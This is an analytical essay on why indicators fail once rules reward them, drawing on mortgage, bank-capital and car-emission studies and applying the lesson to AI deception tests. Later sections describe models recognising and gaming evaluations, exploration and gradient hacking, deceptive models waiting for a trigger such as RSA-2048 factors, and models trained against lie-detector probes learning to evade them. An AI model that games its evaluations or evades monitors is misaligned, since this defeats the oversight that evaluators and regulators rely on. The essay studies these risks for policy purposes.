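The share of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) that American lenders sold to investors rose from an average of about 35% in 1997 to 2000 to about 70% from 2001. Investors could price these loans only on hard information. A lender that planned to keep a loan had good reason to find out about the borrower's employer, but one that planned to sell it would get the same price either way.

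Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, examined how this affected the statistical models that investors and regulators used to predict defaults. They fitted such a model to loans issued between 1997 and 2000. It calculated the chance of default within two years from the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the interest rate and a few other facts. They applied it unchanged to later loans, and it predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. Of the loans issued in 2004, 13.9% defaulted, while the model had predicted about 6%. The average error grew to 14.7 percentage points for loans issued in 2005 and 25.5 for those issued in 2006.

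The pattern of errors suggests that the missing soft information caused them. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small deposits, the people a lender would have learned most about from a conversation. From 2003 they were also larger for loans with little paperwork. Credit scores and relative loan size explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, as one would expect if lenders had stopped considering much else. As a check, Rajan and colleagues used only earlier loans to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, before sales to investors took off. The average error was close to zero.

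Falling house prices are a rival explanation, and they account for much of the error in the last two years. When the researchers re-estimated the model each year on all earlier loans, the error for 2006 fell from 25.5 to 15.1 points. It fell to 6.1 when they also gave the model the later change in house prices in each state, which no forecaster could have known. The remaining 6.1 points probably understate the effect of lenders' behaviour, because the yearly updates had already absorbed some of it. For loans issued from 2001 to 2004, prices kept rising for the next two years, and allowing for them made little difference to the error. Default models have also failed at a time when investors bought almost no mortgages in this way, so the loss of soft information can't explain every such failure.

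Rajan and colleagues looked for signs that borrowers had inflated their credit scores and found no pattern that would explain the errors in predicting defaults. The scores had predicted defaults well partly because lenders used to make other checks as well. An AI developer may similarly employ people who spend weeks talking to a new model to look for odd behavior. If release depended only on a deception test, the company might cut that work. Models with a given test score would then become less safe, even if nobody trained them for the test.

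### German banks

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. From 2007, international rules known as Basel II let German banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. A bank needed less capital for a loan to a company if its model estimated a lower probability that the company would default within a year. Supervisors had to approve each model, and banks had to compare its estimates with actual defaults every year.

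Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank could have some loans under the new rule and others under the old one. The bank estimated default probabilities for both sets of loans, but the estimates affected its capital only for those under the new rule. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to study the 45 German banks that adopted the models, with data on large company loans from 2008 to 2012.

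Two banks that lend to the same company in the same year should estimate about the same probability of default. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they determined how much capital the bank had to hold, as they did under the new rule. Banks estimated an average default probability of 1.8% for loans under the new rule, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of these loans defaulted each year. Their estimates for loans under the old rule were about right or slightly too high. If banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new rule, an increase of 76%.

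The banks seem to have known that these loans were riskier than their models implied, because they charged higher interest on them, even to the same company in the same year. Their estimates for existing loans stayed much the same when those loans moved to the new rule, and the problem was worse in new lending. In 2010, the models understated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by about 1 percentage point more than on loans made in the year before it.

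Behn and colleagues consider deliberate optimisation the most natural explanation but accept that others are possible. The order in which loans moved to the new rule is an unlikely explanation, because supervisors approved the better models first, which should have made estimates under the new rule more accurate.

Those models ranked companies by default risk more accurately than the models still under the old rule. But a capital requirement also depends on the level of risk, and their estimates of its level were wrong. A pass mark for deception would have the same weakness. After developers had adapted, the test might still identify the more honest of two AI models, but a lying rate of 2% in the test could correspond to much more lying in use than before.

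### European cars

European carmakers had their cars' fuel consumption tested on a laboratory treadmill, and the result determined each car's carbon dioxide rating. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average rating of the cars each company sold. It passed the law in 2009 and began enforcing it in 2012. Several countries also started taxing cars according to their ratings.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' laboratory fuel ratings with their fuel use on Dutch roads. Their data came from a fuel-card company whose customers enter their odometer reading at each fill-up, and included 24 million usable fuel purchases by about 266,000 drivers. Cars released between 1998 and 2006 used 12% to 20% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and those released in 2014 used almost 55% more. About 65% of the improvement in ratings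 since the policy began did not occur on the road.

The test rules let companies tape over the seams in a car's bodywork, remove the side mirrors and overinflate the tyres beforehand. The companies also paid the outside facilities that ran the test.

The gap widened for all the main carmakers, but its variation across types of car did not increase. This resembles the version of the worked example in which every developer can game the score equally easily. The ratings probably remained useful for comparing two cars released in the same year, and a regulator who knew the average gap could have corrected for most of the error.

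The study has no comparison group, because every carmaker faced the limit at the same time. The drivers mostly used company cars and may not drive like other people. This affects the measured size of the gap more than its trend, unless their driving changed over the period. When Reynaert and Sallee controlled for factors such as the type of car, the season and the distance driven, the gap still widened by 34 to 46 percentage points.

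Customers had little reason to punish this sort of gaming. In the researchers' simulations, it kept prices down by sparing companies more expensive ways of meeting the limit, and buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost by trusting inaccurate ratings. Businesses that buy access to AI models might also tolerate a gamed safety score if the alternative were a more expensive or less capable model.

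The table gives all three results as the share of the true outcome that the indicator missed. The figure for banks treats their estimates under the old rule as accurate.

| Field | Outcome | Share missed before the change | Share missed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| American mortgages | Default within two years | About 0% | 56% (loans issued in 2004) |
| German bank loans | Default within one year | About 0% | 22–29% |
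| European cars | Fuel used on the road | 11–17% | About 35% (cars released in 2014) |

These cases are probably not typical, because researchers are more likely to study an indicator that has visibly failed than one that has stayed accurate. The cases show how bad a breakdown can be in a field with professional supervisors and plenty of data.

### The evidence from monetary policy

The economists whose models Lucas attacked doubted from the start that the effect was large. As Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) recount in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, Alan Blinder, Lawrence Klein and others questioned whether changes in people's behaviour explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Models open to Lucas's objection never disappeared, and the French Treasury was still using one in 2015.

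Several studies found that the US Federal Reserve changed how strongly it responded to inflation and output over the post-war decades. If Lucas was right, equations that ignored expectations should have shifted when the Fed's responses changed. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003), in *Are Deep Parameters Stable?*, pointed out that little effort had gone into checking this, and developed tests for the small models economists use to analyse monetary policy. Tests of this kind have usually found no significant shift in equations without expectations.

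Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, explained how this could happen even if Lucas's reasoning was correct. An equation can look stable because policy hardly changed, or because the equation's coefficients depend only weakly on policy. He simulated economies in which people look ahead and the central bank changes its rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had. He then fitted an equation without expectations to the simulated data, tested whether it had shifted, and found it remarkably stable.

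His formulas show why. One coefficient in the equation is the fraction of this quarter's output gap (the difference between actual and normal output) that carries over to the next quarter, other things being equal. Suppose the central bank switches from responding weakly to inflation and output to responding strongly. If people give moderate weight to the future, the coefficient falls only from 0.92 to 0.88. If they base their decisions almost entirely on what they expect, it falls from 0.65 to 0.37. Lucas's effect occurs in both cases, but an economist with a few decades of data would struggle to detect the smaller change.

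In 2001, Jesper Lindé had also simulated an economy in which the critique held by construction, but he found large shifts in the fitted equations and argued that the usual tests could miss them in samples of realistic size. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's model reproduced the fluctuations of real economies poorly and described policy in terms of the money supply, which is hard to interpret for much of the period. Those are fair reasons to doubt the size of the shifts Lindé found, but they don't answer his point about the tests, because a test that can miss large shifts can't show that the shifts in real economies were small.

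Surico and Lubik (2010), in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, identified another way to miss a breakdown. In their simulations, a change in the central bank's rule altered both an equation's coefficients and the size of its random errors. A test that assumes the errors stayed the same size may therefore miss the change in the coefficients.

Both problems would affect an AI regulator. In the worked example, a rule that makes each point worth 2 cuts the slope of the line from 0.80 to 0.44. It also nearly triples the variation in safety that the score leaves unexplained, from 0.8 to 2.2. With data on ten developers before the rule and ten after it, a rough calculation suggests that a standard test would miss the change in slope more than half the time. The old line's average error of 2 would be easier to detect, provided the regulator could observe how safe the models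 really were.

### Modest interventions

In 2003, the economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha called a policy intervention *modest* if people can mistake it for the ordinary variation of the existing policy. People then have no reason to revise their view of the policy regime, so old statistics should predict the intervention's effects reasonably well.

Suppose a central bank's interest rate typically differs from what people expect by about 0.25 percentage points each quarter, randomly up or down. One such surprise is unremarkable. Four in a row in the same direction add up to a full point, twice the typical total for a year. A total that large should happen by chance only about one year in twenty, so by then many people would suspect a new policy.

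A policy worth analysing may easily exceed this limit. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, calculated the interest rates that would have best stabilised the American economy in 2006 and 2007. When they assumed that each rate would come as a surprise, their methods produced much higher rates than the Federal Reserve set. They concede that this assumption is less credible because the surprises had to be large for several quarters in a row. They analyse announced policies separately, because an announcement changes expectations directly.

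An AI regulator could make modest use of an alignment indicator, for example by asking a single developer for one extra test result during an investigation, or by giving a score slight weight among many other considerations. If each point were worth only 0.5 in the worked example, the slope would fall from 0.80 to 0.76 and the old line would be wrong by 0.5 on average. A pass mark can't be modest, because developers have to know about it to comply and its purpose is to change what they do.

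### A school subsidy in Mexico

Between 1997 and 1999 the Mexican government tested a programme called Progresa, which paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. It chose at random which villages would receive the payments, which came to roughly a quarter of average household income. The economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin built a structural model of how parents decide about schooling and family size, and used it to predict attendance under the programme.

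In *Evaluating Conditional Cash Transfer Policies with Machine Learning Methods*, Chen (2018) trained five machine-learning models only on children whose families had not received payments, then used them to predict school attendance among children whose families had. All five had smaller average errors than the structural model (2.15 to 2.54 percentage points, against 2.76), although the Lucas critique implies that they should have done badly because they did not model how parents decide. Chen concluded that the critique may not matter much in practice, at least for programmes of this type.

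The detailed results support a weaker conclusion. Two of the five models did not include household income, so the payments could not affect their predictions. One of these models predicted that 80.3% of girls aged 12 to 15 in the villages with payments would attend school, and 76.2% did. In the villages without payments, only 67.3% of such girls attended that year, and the model overestimated their attendance too. Its prediction for the villages with payments was fairly close because the payments raised attendance towards an estimate that was already too high. Among boys of the same age, attendance was about 77% with or without the payments, so there was no effect to predict.

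The structural model did better when Chen used each model to simulate families' decisions from marriage onwards. Its errors stayed within about 10 percentage points, while some of the machine-learning models were off by more than 30. Chen attributes these larger errors largely to poor predictions of income, pregnancy and failure at school. The simulation covered families who had not yet been paid, so it does not test the critique. It suggests, though, that a theory of behaviour helps most when data are scarce, as they are for a regulator with a dozen developers to learn from.

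### What made breakdowns large, and whether it applies to AI

People in the monetary studies had nothing to gain from making an economist's equation wrong. They adapted only as far as their own plans required, and the policy changes were fairly small. British banks also had no such motive, but the Bank of England's equations still failed badly after the much larger reform of 1971. The size of the breakdown therefore depends a lot on how large the change is for the people who have to respond to it.

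The German study gives the best evidence on how the size of the stakes matters, because it compares banks under the same rule. Behn and colleagues found that banks' models understated risk most for the safest companies, where a small reduction in the estimate saved the most capital. Banks with little capital to spare also reported lower probabilities of default than better-funded banks did for the same company. European carmakers had a lot at stake too, since they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car if they had left their cars unchanged.

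AI developers would face stakes at least as high if a rule blocked the release of any model that failed a test. Much less depends on any single alignment score under the rules in force at the end of 2026, so these rules have probably distorted scores less than a rule like that would.

Gaming the rules was cheap in all three regulated fields. Taping up a car costs almost nothing, and mortgage lenders saved money by asking fewer questions. Among the German banks, the gap between capital requirements and actual losses was wider where the rules let banks estimate more of the quantities themselves. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) add that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits this discretion, and they see advantages in simpler rules.

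AI developers have similar discretion under the EU's Code, and they can also easily submit the best of several versions of a model. But nobody has published a good estimate of how hard it is to lower a model's lying rate in a well-designed deception test without making the model more honest. We also don't know whether this is about equally hard for every company, as it seems to have been for carmakers, so the test might not rank developers correctly by how honest their models are.

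Companies with specialist staff learn faster than the general public. The gap between the rated and real fuel use of European cars had widened by about 18 percentage points by 2011, a year before the EU began to enforce its limit, although some national taxes had already taken effect. German banks' estimates were too low from the first year of data. The few leading AI developers have expert staff and release new models every few months, so they would probably adapt within a year or two, and a model that recognises a test can adapt during it.

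It is less clear how much it helps to observe the outcome afterwards. Defaults became known within a year or two, and anyone with fuel receipts could have checked a car's rating, yet the indicators still failed. German banks were even required to correct models that did not match actual defaults, but their estimates stayed too low for all five years of the study. Observing the outcome did let researchers measure the errors, and it made partial repairs possible, such as the yearly updates that removed about 40% of the error in the mortgage model.

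AI regulators may lack the kind of record that mortgage defaults provided. Lenders know when a borrower stops paying, but a user who believes a model's lie doesn't know there is anything to report. Incident reports capture some failures, and developers can find others by searching their usage logs, but nobody knows what share of deception in actual use either method finds. A deception test could therefore lose as much accuracy as the mortgage models did without anyone being able to show it.

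## What makes a relationship structural

The mortgage models predicted defaults well as long as loan officers kept asking questions that the models left out. The default records did not show this dependence until lenders stopped asking. A regulator would therefore want to know in advance which changes a relationship can hold under.

A relationship is *structural* relative to a stated class of policy changes if it stays the same under all of them. In symbols, let R be the set of rules a regulator might adopt, and let A(r) be the relationship that holds under rule r. Then A is structural relative to R if A(r) = A(r′) for every pair of rules r and r′ in R. Every relationship is structural if R contains only the rule now in force, and perhaps none is if R contains every conceivable rule.

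In the version of the worked example where nobody can game the deception test, the measurement relation (score equals real safety plus luck) is structural relative to changes in λ, the reward per point. The line that predicts safety from the score is not structural, because when λ rises from 0 to 2, developers become safer on average and the line shifts from 1 + 0.8 × score to 1.4 + 0.8 × score.

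A regulator that knows the measurement relation can work out the new line without observing real safety. Suppose it knows that luck has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it sees scores under the new rule with a mean of 7 and a variance of 5. Real safety must then have a mean of 7 and a variance of 4, which is enough to calculate the line. If developers can game the test, scores average 10, and the same calculation would lead the regulator to conclude that real safety also averages 10, when it averages 7.

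### Autonomy

Economists discussed this idea long before Lucas. Ragnar Frisch called it *autonomy* in a 1938 memorandum on early statistical models of the business cycle. Trygve Haavelmo developed it further in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944), using a car as an example. Someone driving on a flat, dry road can measure precisely how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator. That relationship is good enough to drive by, but it may fail as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and heat are much more autonomous because they describe some parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others.

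Autonomy in this sense is a matter of degree. Haavelmo imagined all the structures an economy might have, with a measure of how important or credible each group of them is. A relation is more autonomous if it holds in a larger group, by this measure. He called a relation *confluent* if it results from combining two or more others. A confluent relation is never more autonomous than the relations it combines, and it usually becomes less autonomous as their number grows.

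The line that predicts safety from a test score is confluent because it depends on how the test works, how much developers care about safety, what they gain from a higher score and how easily they can game the test. A change in any of these can move the line.

A relation can also last for decades without being autonomous, only because nothing it depends on has changed, as the Bank of England's money equations did while the banks' cartel lasted. Haavelmo showed that if all the outside influences on an economy follow steady paths over time, an economist may be able to write one variable as a function of almost any other. The fit can be excellent, but the economist can't use it to predict what would happen if someone changed one of those influences separately. For example, if lying rates fell over the same years in which developers hired more safety staff and built larger models, no one could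 tell from the trend alone which of the two mattered.

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) quotes a comparison that Haavelmo drew in 1943 between an astronomer, who forecasts events but cannot interfere with them, and a planner, who can. The astronomer hopes that a system that fitted the past will fit the future. The planner intends to change part of the system and has to assume that certain other parts will stay the same.

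It is not always obvious which parts those are. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one speaker described Frisch's autonomous feature as something like a parameter that stays the same when other things change. Haavelmo pointed out there that the link between past and future, rather than the expected value of *y* for a given *x*, may be such a parameter. The ungameable deception test is an example.

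Haavelmo offered no mathematical procedure for finding autonomous relations. He called finding them an art, one that requires knowing how the mechanism works and making a good guess about which parts are independent of each other.

### Structural for which changes

Leonid Hurwicz stated the definition most clearly in 1962, according to *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010). He called a relationship structural if a class of policy interventions leaves it unchanged, so that economists can use it to forecast the effects of policies in that class. The class need not include all interventions, as Heckman (2023) stresses in *Econometric Causality*. Calling a relationship structural without naming the class therefore leaves unclear which policies' effects it can be used to forecast.

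Many economists now use "structural" for any explicit mathematical model of people's choices, which is different from a relationship that stays the same when the rules change. A detailed model of how developers respond to a test can have parameters that change with every new rule, and a simple correlation may happen to hold under all the rules being considered.

In 1953, Jacob Marschak made a related practical point that Heckman calls Marschak's Maxim. Many policy questions can be answered without knowing every parameter of a system, using only some combination of parameters that the policy doesn't change. This combination is often easier to estimate than its separate parts. A policymaker's information needs therefore depend on the change under consideration.

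The worked example with gaming shows that a regulator can answer some questions without knowing every parameter. To find average safety at λ = 2, it can subtract 2 × 1.5 for score-specific work from the average score of 10 and get the correct answer, 7. It needs to know only the average ease of gaming, not how much each developer cares about safety. To compare two developers, it needs to know how easily each can game the test. If it keeps the present rule and can eventually observe safety, it needs none of these numbers, because it can fit a new line to current data.

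### Causes and symptoms of safety

Suppose half of all developers cleaned their training data by removing examples that reward lying, and their models lie in 4% of conversations. The other half did not, and their models lie in 10%. The more honest models also say "I'm not sure" more often, because an honest model admits what it doesn't know. In the records, whether the data was cleaned and how often a model uses the phrase are equally good predictors of how often it lies.

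If a regulator rewards the phrase, every developer can train its model to use it. The old records then predict a lying rate of 4% for everyone, but the average stays at 7%, because the phrase was only a symptom of safety and never made any model honest. If the regulator rewards the cleaning instead, even a developer that cares only about the reward ends up with a model that lies in about 4% of conversations, because the cleaning does reduce lying, provided that it works as well for developers that newly adopt it. If the phrase and the cleaning had always appeared together, no amount of data from before the rule could have shown which one reduced lying.

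The regulator would see only a report of the data cleaning. A developer could delete the easiest examples and claim the cleaning was finished. A rule that rewards a cause still requires measuring that cause, and developers can game this measurement too. However, an auditor may find a training dataset easier to check than a model's honesty.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the difference between causes and symptoms into a statistical method. Suppose researchers have data on an outcome Y from several environments, such as different experiments. If X contains all the direct causes of Y, then

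Y = g(X, ε)

where the function g and the distribution of the random errors ε are the same in every environment, even if the causes themselves vary a great deal. The researchers try every possible set of predictors, discard each set whose relation to Y differs between environments, and accept as causes only the variables that appear in all the remaining sets. In one example, from experiments that switched off individual genes, the activity of a certain gene varied more in the experiments than in ordinary samples. Its relation to the activity of a second gene showed no significant change.

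The method requires that nobody intervenes on Y itself or on a hidden variable that influences both Y and its causes. This condition helps explain why test scores fail as indicators of safety. Real safety is a cause of the score, so the relation from safety to score should be stable as long as nobody acts on the score directly, but work aimed specifically at the score does act on it directly. Inferring safety from the score means predicting a cause from its effect, and that relation isn't guaranteed to be stable even when everyone is honest.

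Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, extended the idea from making predictions to choosing actions, such as the dose of a blood-thinning drug. They argue that invariance matters only if some relevant variables are unobserved. A regulator is nearly always in that position, because it can't see how much of a score comes from score-specific work. They also note that purely predictive methods do best when the future resembles the past. An indicator chosen because it will stay reliable after a rule takes effect may therefore look less accurate than other indicators before then.

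### Rewarding improvement

Computer scientists study rules of this kind as *strategic classification*, in which people change their characteristics because an algorithm uses them to make a decision. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) give the example of a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. The policy improves the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers merely tend to contribute, applicants can add contributions without getting better.

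They define the improvement a rule produces as the average true quality after people have adapted minus the average before. If the difference is positive, the rule "incentivizes improvement"; otherwise, it incentivises gaming. By this definition, the rule in the worked example with λ = 2 incentivises improvement, even though it makes the indicator less accurate.

The paper's main result is that anyone who can reliably design rules that reward improvement must also be able to tell causes from effects. Suppose a procedure takes data on people's characteristics and the costs of changing them, then returns either a rule that produces improvement or a report that no such rule exists. We know that A and B are directly linked, but not which one causes the other. We set B as the quality to improve and specify that people can change only A. If A causes B, some rule will work and the procedure must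 find one. If B causes A, changing A can't affect B, so the procedure must report that no rule exists. The result therefore shows the direction of the link, and repeating this for every link reveals the whole causal structure.

The proof assumes that one can always improve an effect by changing its cause in some way, which is true in many standard models but not all. Since observational data generally can't settle the direction of a link, the machine would need some other source of knowledge. Experiments can supply that knowledge, and so can an understanding of how the system works, so Miller and colleagues do not conclude that good rules are impossible. But a regulator can't just pick the indicator with the highest past correlation and expect improvement to follow.

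A rule can also succeed while rewarding only a symptom. Miller and colleagues describe a case in which a cause X raises quality Y, which in turn raises a symptom Z, and the rule depends only on Z. People choose how much to change X and Z directly, and the effort required includes a term for changing both at once. If that term is −0.5, so that working on the cause makes the symptom easier to change, average quality rises by 0.5. If the term is zero, quality stays the same, and if it is +0.5, quality falls by 0.5. A driving test works for a similar reason, because learning to drive well makes the test easier to pass.

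Many models in this field assume that a person's true quality stays fixed while their visible characteristics change. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops that assumption and trains an algorithm to allow for changes in both at once. An AI regulator would also have to allow for both.

### Whether anything stays fixed

Economists have searched for structural parameters for decades. In *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, Heckman (1999) judged the record "at best, mixed", because economic data had yielded few stable parameters. Rust, in *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, argues that there may be no truly policy-invariant parameters. But there have been successes. In his 2010 review, Heckman recalls that he and a colleague tested models of a job-training programme against data from before the programme began. The models that passed gave estimates close to those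 from a randomised experiment.

The parameters in the worked example are open to the same doubt. A rule could change developers' concern for safety, and developers would probably find a test easier to game as their staff gained practice with it. Haavelmo anticipated the general problem when he called autonomy "a highly relative concept", since any set of relations might follow from a more basic set that nobody has found yet.

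Another objection is that Lucas treated a policy change as something a government simply decides, and asked how people would respond. Governments change their policies for reasons, such as a recession or an election, and people who understand those reasons will partly expect the change. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports that the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that this leaves Lucas's strategy vulnerable to the logic of his own critique. Grossman proposes modelling the policymaker's choices too, and accepts that this shifts attention from the effects of policies to their causes.

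For an AI regulator, this means that a pass mark of 2% is only part of the policy. If everyone expects the regulator to tighten the mark after a scandal and relax it when foreign competitors catch up, developers will plan for both. An indicator would have to remain valid under this whole pattern of responses. Advice is one of the things that policymakers respond to, and Grossman keeps a role for it. Without that role, the objection taken to its limit would leave an adviser with nothing to recommend, because circumstances would already determine the policymaker's decision.

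Neither objection rules out a relationship that is stable over a limited range, and many decisions need nothing more. The driver on the flat road can rely on the accelerator. Haavelmo suggested looking for relations that would survive the changes most likely to occur, since these will last in practice. In *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, Wang (2026) calculates what would have happened under different interest rates, assuming that monetary policy affects households and companies only through the interest rates they expect. Wang considers these calculations most credible for short periods and moderate changes, much as Leeper and Zha did with modest interventions.

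This reply is convincing for adjustments to an existing rule. A regulator that has enforced a 3% limit on lying for several years could reasonably use its records to judge a limit of 2.5%. The reply is much less convincing for the first limit a regulator sets, which can't be a modest change to an existing one.

### A checklist for any indicator

Anyone who proposes an alignment indicator for use in a rule should be able to answer four questions about it.

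1. *Which relation must hold?* The answer should describe how the indicator depends on real safety, and it should be specific enough to be wrong. An example would be that a model which lies in 1% of test tasks will lie in no more than 3% of comparable real ones. A long record of correlation is not an answer.

2. *Under which adaptations must it hold?* The list should cover what developers might do, such as training on similar tasks or submitting the best of several versions. It should also cover changes that no developer or regulator chooses, such as models getting better at recognising tests. An indicator may survive some of these and not others, and the proposal should name the ones it excludes.

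3. *What would it cost to break?* The relevant comparison is between the cost of raising the score alone, the cost of making the model safer and the value of passing. In the worked example at λ = 2, the distortion is 3 points if k, the ease of gaming, is 1.5 but only 0.2 if k is 0.1. A symptom that is very expensive to fake can therefore be a better indicator than a cause that is easy to misreport. The estimate will need updating as developers gain practice.

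4. *What observation would reveal a break?* Following Peters and colleagues, a regulator could estimate the relation separately where developers have much to gain from the score and where they have little, then compare the results. Agreement is reassuring only if the incentives really differ and the regulator has some independent evidence of real safety in both settings. It should decide beforehand how large a difference would make it stop relying on the indicator. If no feasible observation could show that the relation had failed, the rule rests on an assumption that nobody can check.

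## Which alignment indicators could be structural

A deception test does poorly on this checklist. Its scores can become unreliable if a model is trained on similar tasks or recognises the test. A developer may be able to break the test with little effort, and a regulator who sees only the scores may never notice. Regulators could instead look at a model's internal workings, its visible reasoning, records of its training, incidents in actual use, or mathematical proofs about some narrow part of its behaviour.

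### When a behavioural test can be trusted

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger examined what we have to assume to trust different kinds of test. For an ordinary behavioural test, we have to assume that the model isn't trying to game it. The test can't provide evidence for this, because a model that games it successfully gives the same answers as an honest one.

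Hubinger argues that a cautious enough model would have the advantage over evaluators who try to build tests it can't tell from real use, because some things are easy to check and almost impossible to fake. His example, from the researcher Paul Christiano, is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A model could behave well until somebody shows it the two primes, which it could confirm with one multiplication. Evaluators don't know the primes, so they can't stage the situation in which the model would misbehave.

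Tests that begin by training the model are harder to game. To find out whether a model can set up cloud servers and train another model on them, evaluators could let it try many times and reward each success. To appear incapable, the model would have to avoid ever succeeding, because training would reinforce any success. Hubinger calls this *exploration hacking*. Evaluators could also train the model on correct examples of the same kind as the test questions. To fail after that, the model would have to influence how training changes its own parameters. Hubinger calls this *gradient hacking* and expects it to remain very difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

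Both methods measure capability, not what a model would do unasked. Hubinger concluded that the kinds of test most likely to stay trustworthy can't measure alignment, and that regulators probably shouldn't entrench the kind designed to measure it.

This argument is strongest for models that would deceive their evaluators. Hubinger thinks such models are quite likely to arise, and anyone who disagrees can give behavioural tests more weight. But a regulator needs evidence other than those tests to judge how likely such models are. In 2023 Hubinger also thought the problem could wait, because few models were capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That is less reassuring now that a model has tried to attack real people during an evaluation.

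### Internal workings

Lying usually requires keeping track of the truth, which should leave traces in a model's activations whatever the model writes. Researchers look for these traces with probes, which are classifiers trained on activations. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites earlier probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in test scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

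A probe gives a result without explaining it, so researchers have also tried to interpret the individual parts of the network. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of *neurons*, small units that each compute one number. The neuron multiplies a fixed pattern by that number and adds the result to the model's running state, which later layers use. For years most researchers believed that a typical neuron mixed unrelated concepts and could not be interpreted. A 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

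Cammarata's 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is much more encouraging. It estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

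*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to make predictions. An AI judge read a description of a neuron and predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, though the comparison passages were random text, which made the test easier. The researchers also replaced neurons' activity with a simulation based only on the descriptions. When the neurons were strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage that removing their activity did to the model's predictions.

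Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons divide up a model's computation about as economically as the artificial features that researchers train separate networks to find. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the running state. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases.

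The best reason to include such readings in a rule comes from the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). It examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A test of what the model knows would give a lower score in both cases, but looking at the neurons distinguished hiding from removal. Looking at neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models after further training.

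A probe works in a rule only if it misses about the same share of lies in actual use as it did when researchers tested it. The obvious threat is a developer that trains its model on the probe's verdicts. Cundy and Gleave set up such a case. They trained a probe on a small number of labelled answers and used it to help simulated reviewers who would otherwise prefer deceptive answers to honest ones. Then they trained a small language model to produce the answers the reviewers preferred. An honest answer scored 1 point, a lie the probe missed scored 2, and a lie it caught scored −1.

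The result depended heavily on how good the probe was. When it caught 95% of the lies in the original data, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers. When it caught 57%, the model lied in 93% of its answers, and the probe missed almost all of these lies. The model had learned which lies the probe missed, so lying scored higher than honesty. If the probe had caught a random 57% of the model's lies, lying would have scored 2 × 0.43 − 0.57, or about 0.3 points per answer, compared with 1 point for honesty.

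A training method that gave the model less chance to experiment with its own answers also made honesty more likely, as did a stronger penalty for drifting from an honest starting model. Training against a probe can therefore produce either honesty or evasion. The experiment is less informative about whether a model would learn to disguise its internal state, because Cundy and Gleave ran the probe on the original model as it read the answers, rather than on the trained model. So the trained model could beat the probe only through its choice of words.

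Evasion was easy here, but the model had only 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear how the difficulty changes with size. Probes tend to become more accurate as models grow, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn what a probe misses. A developer could also apply a weaker form of the same pressure without training on the probe, by keeping whichever version of a model gets the best readings.

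Most of the evasive model's answers scored low enough to pass, but many scored well above the honest ones, a pattern that matched neither the honest nor the deceptive examples. A regulator would have needed the full scores, not just the pass or fail results, to notice this. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping some monitors out of training to check whether a model has adapted to the others.

A separate problem is that an indicator may not measure what it seems to measure. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a single direction in a model's activations that produced four different behaviours when applied at four different strengths. A probe trained to find a "deception direction" may therefore also respond to things other than deception.

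Individual neurons could be harder to read in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per word fragment to keep its predictions almost intact. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the Goodfire methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

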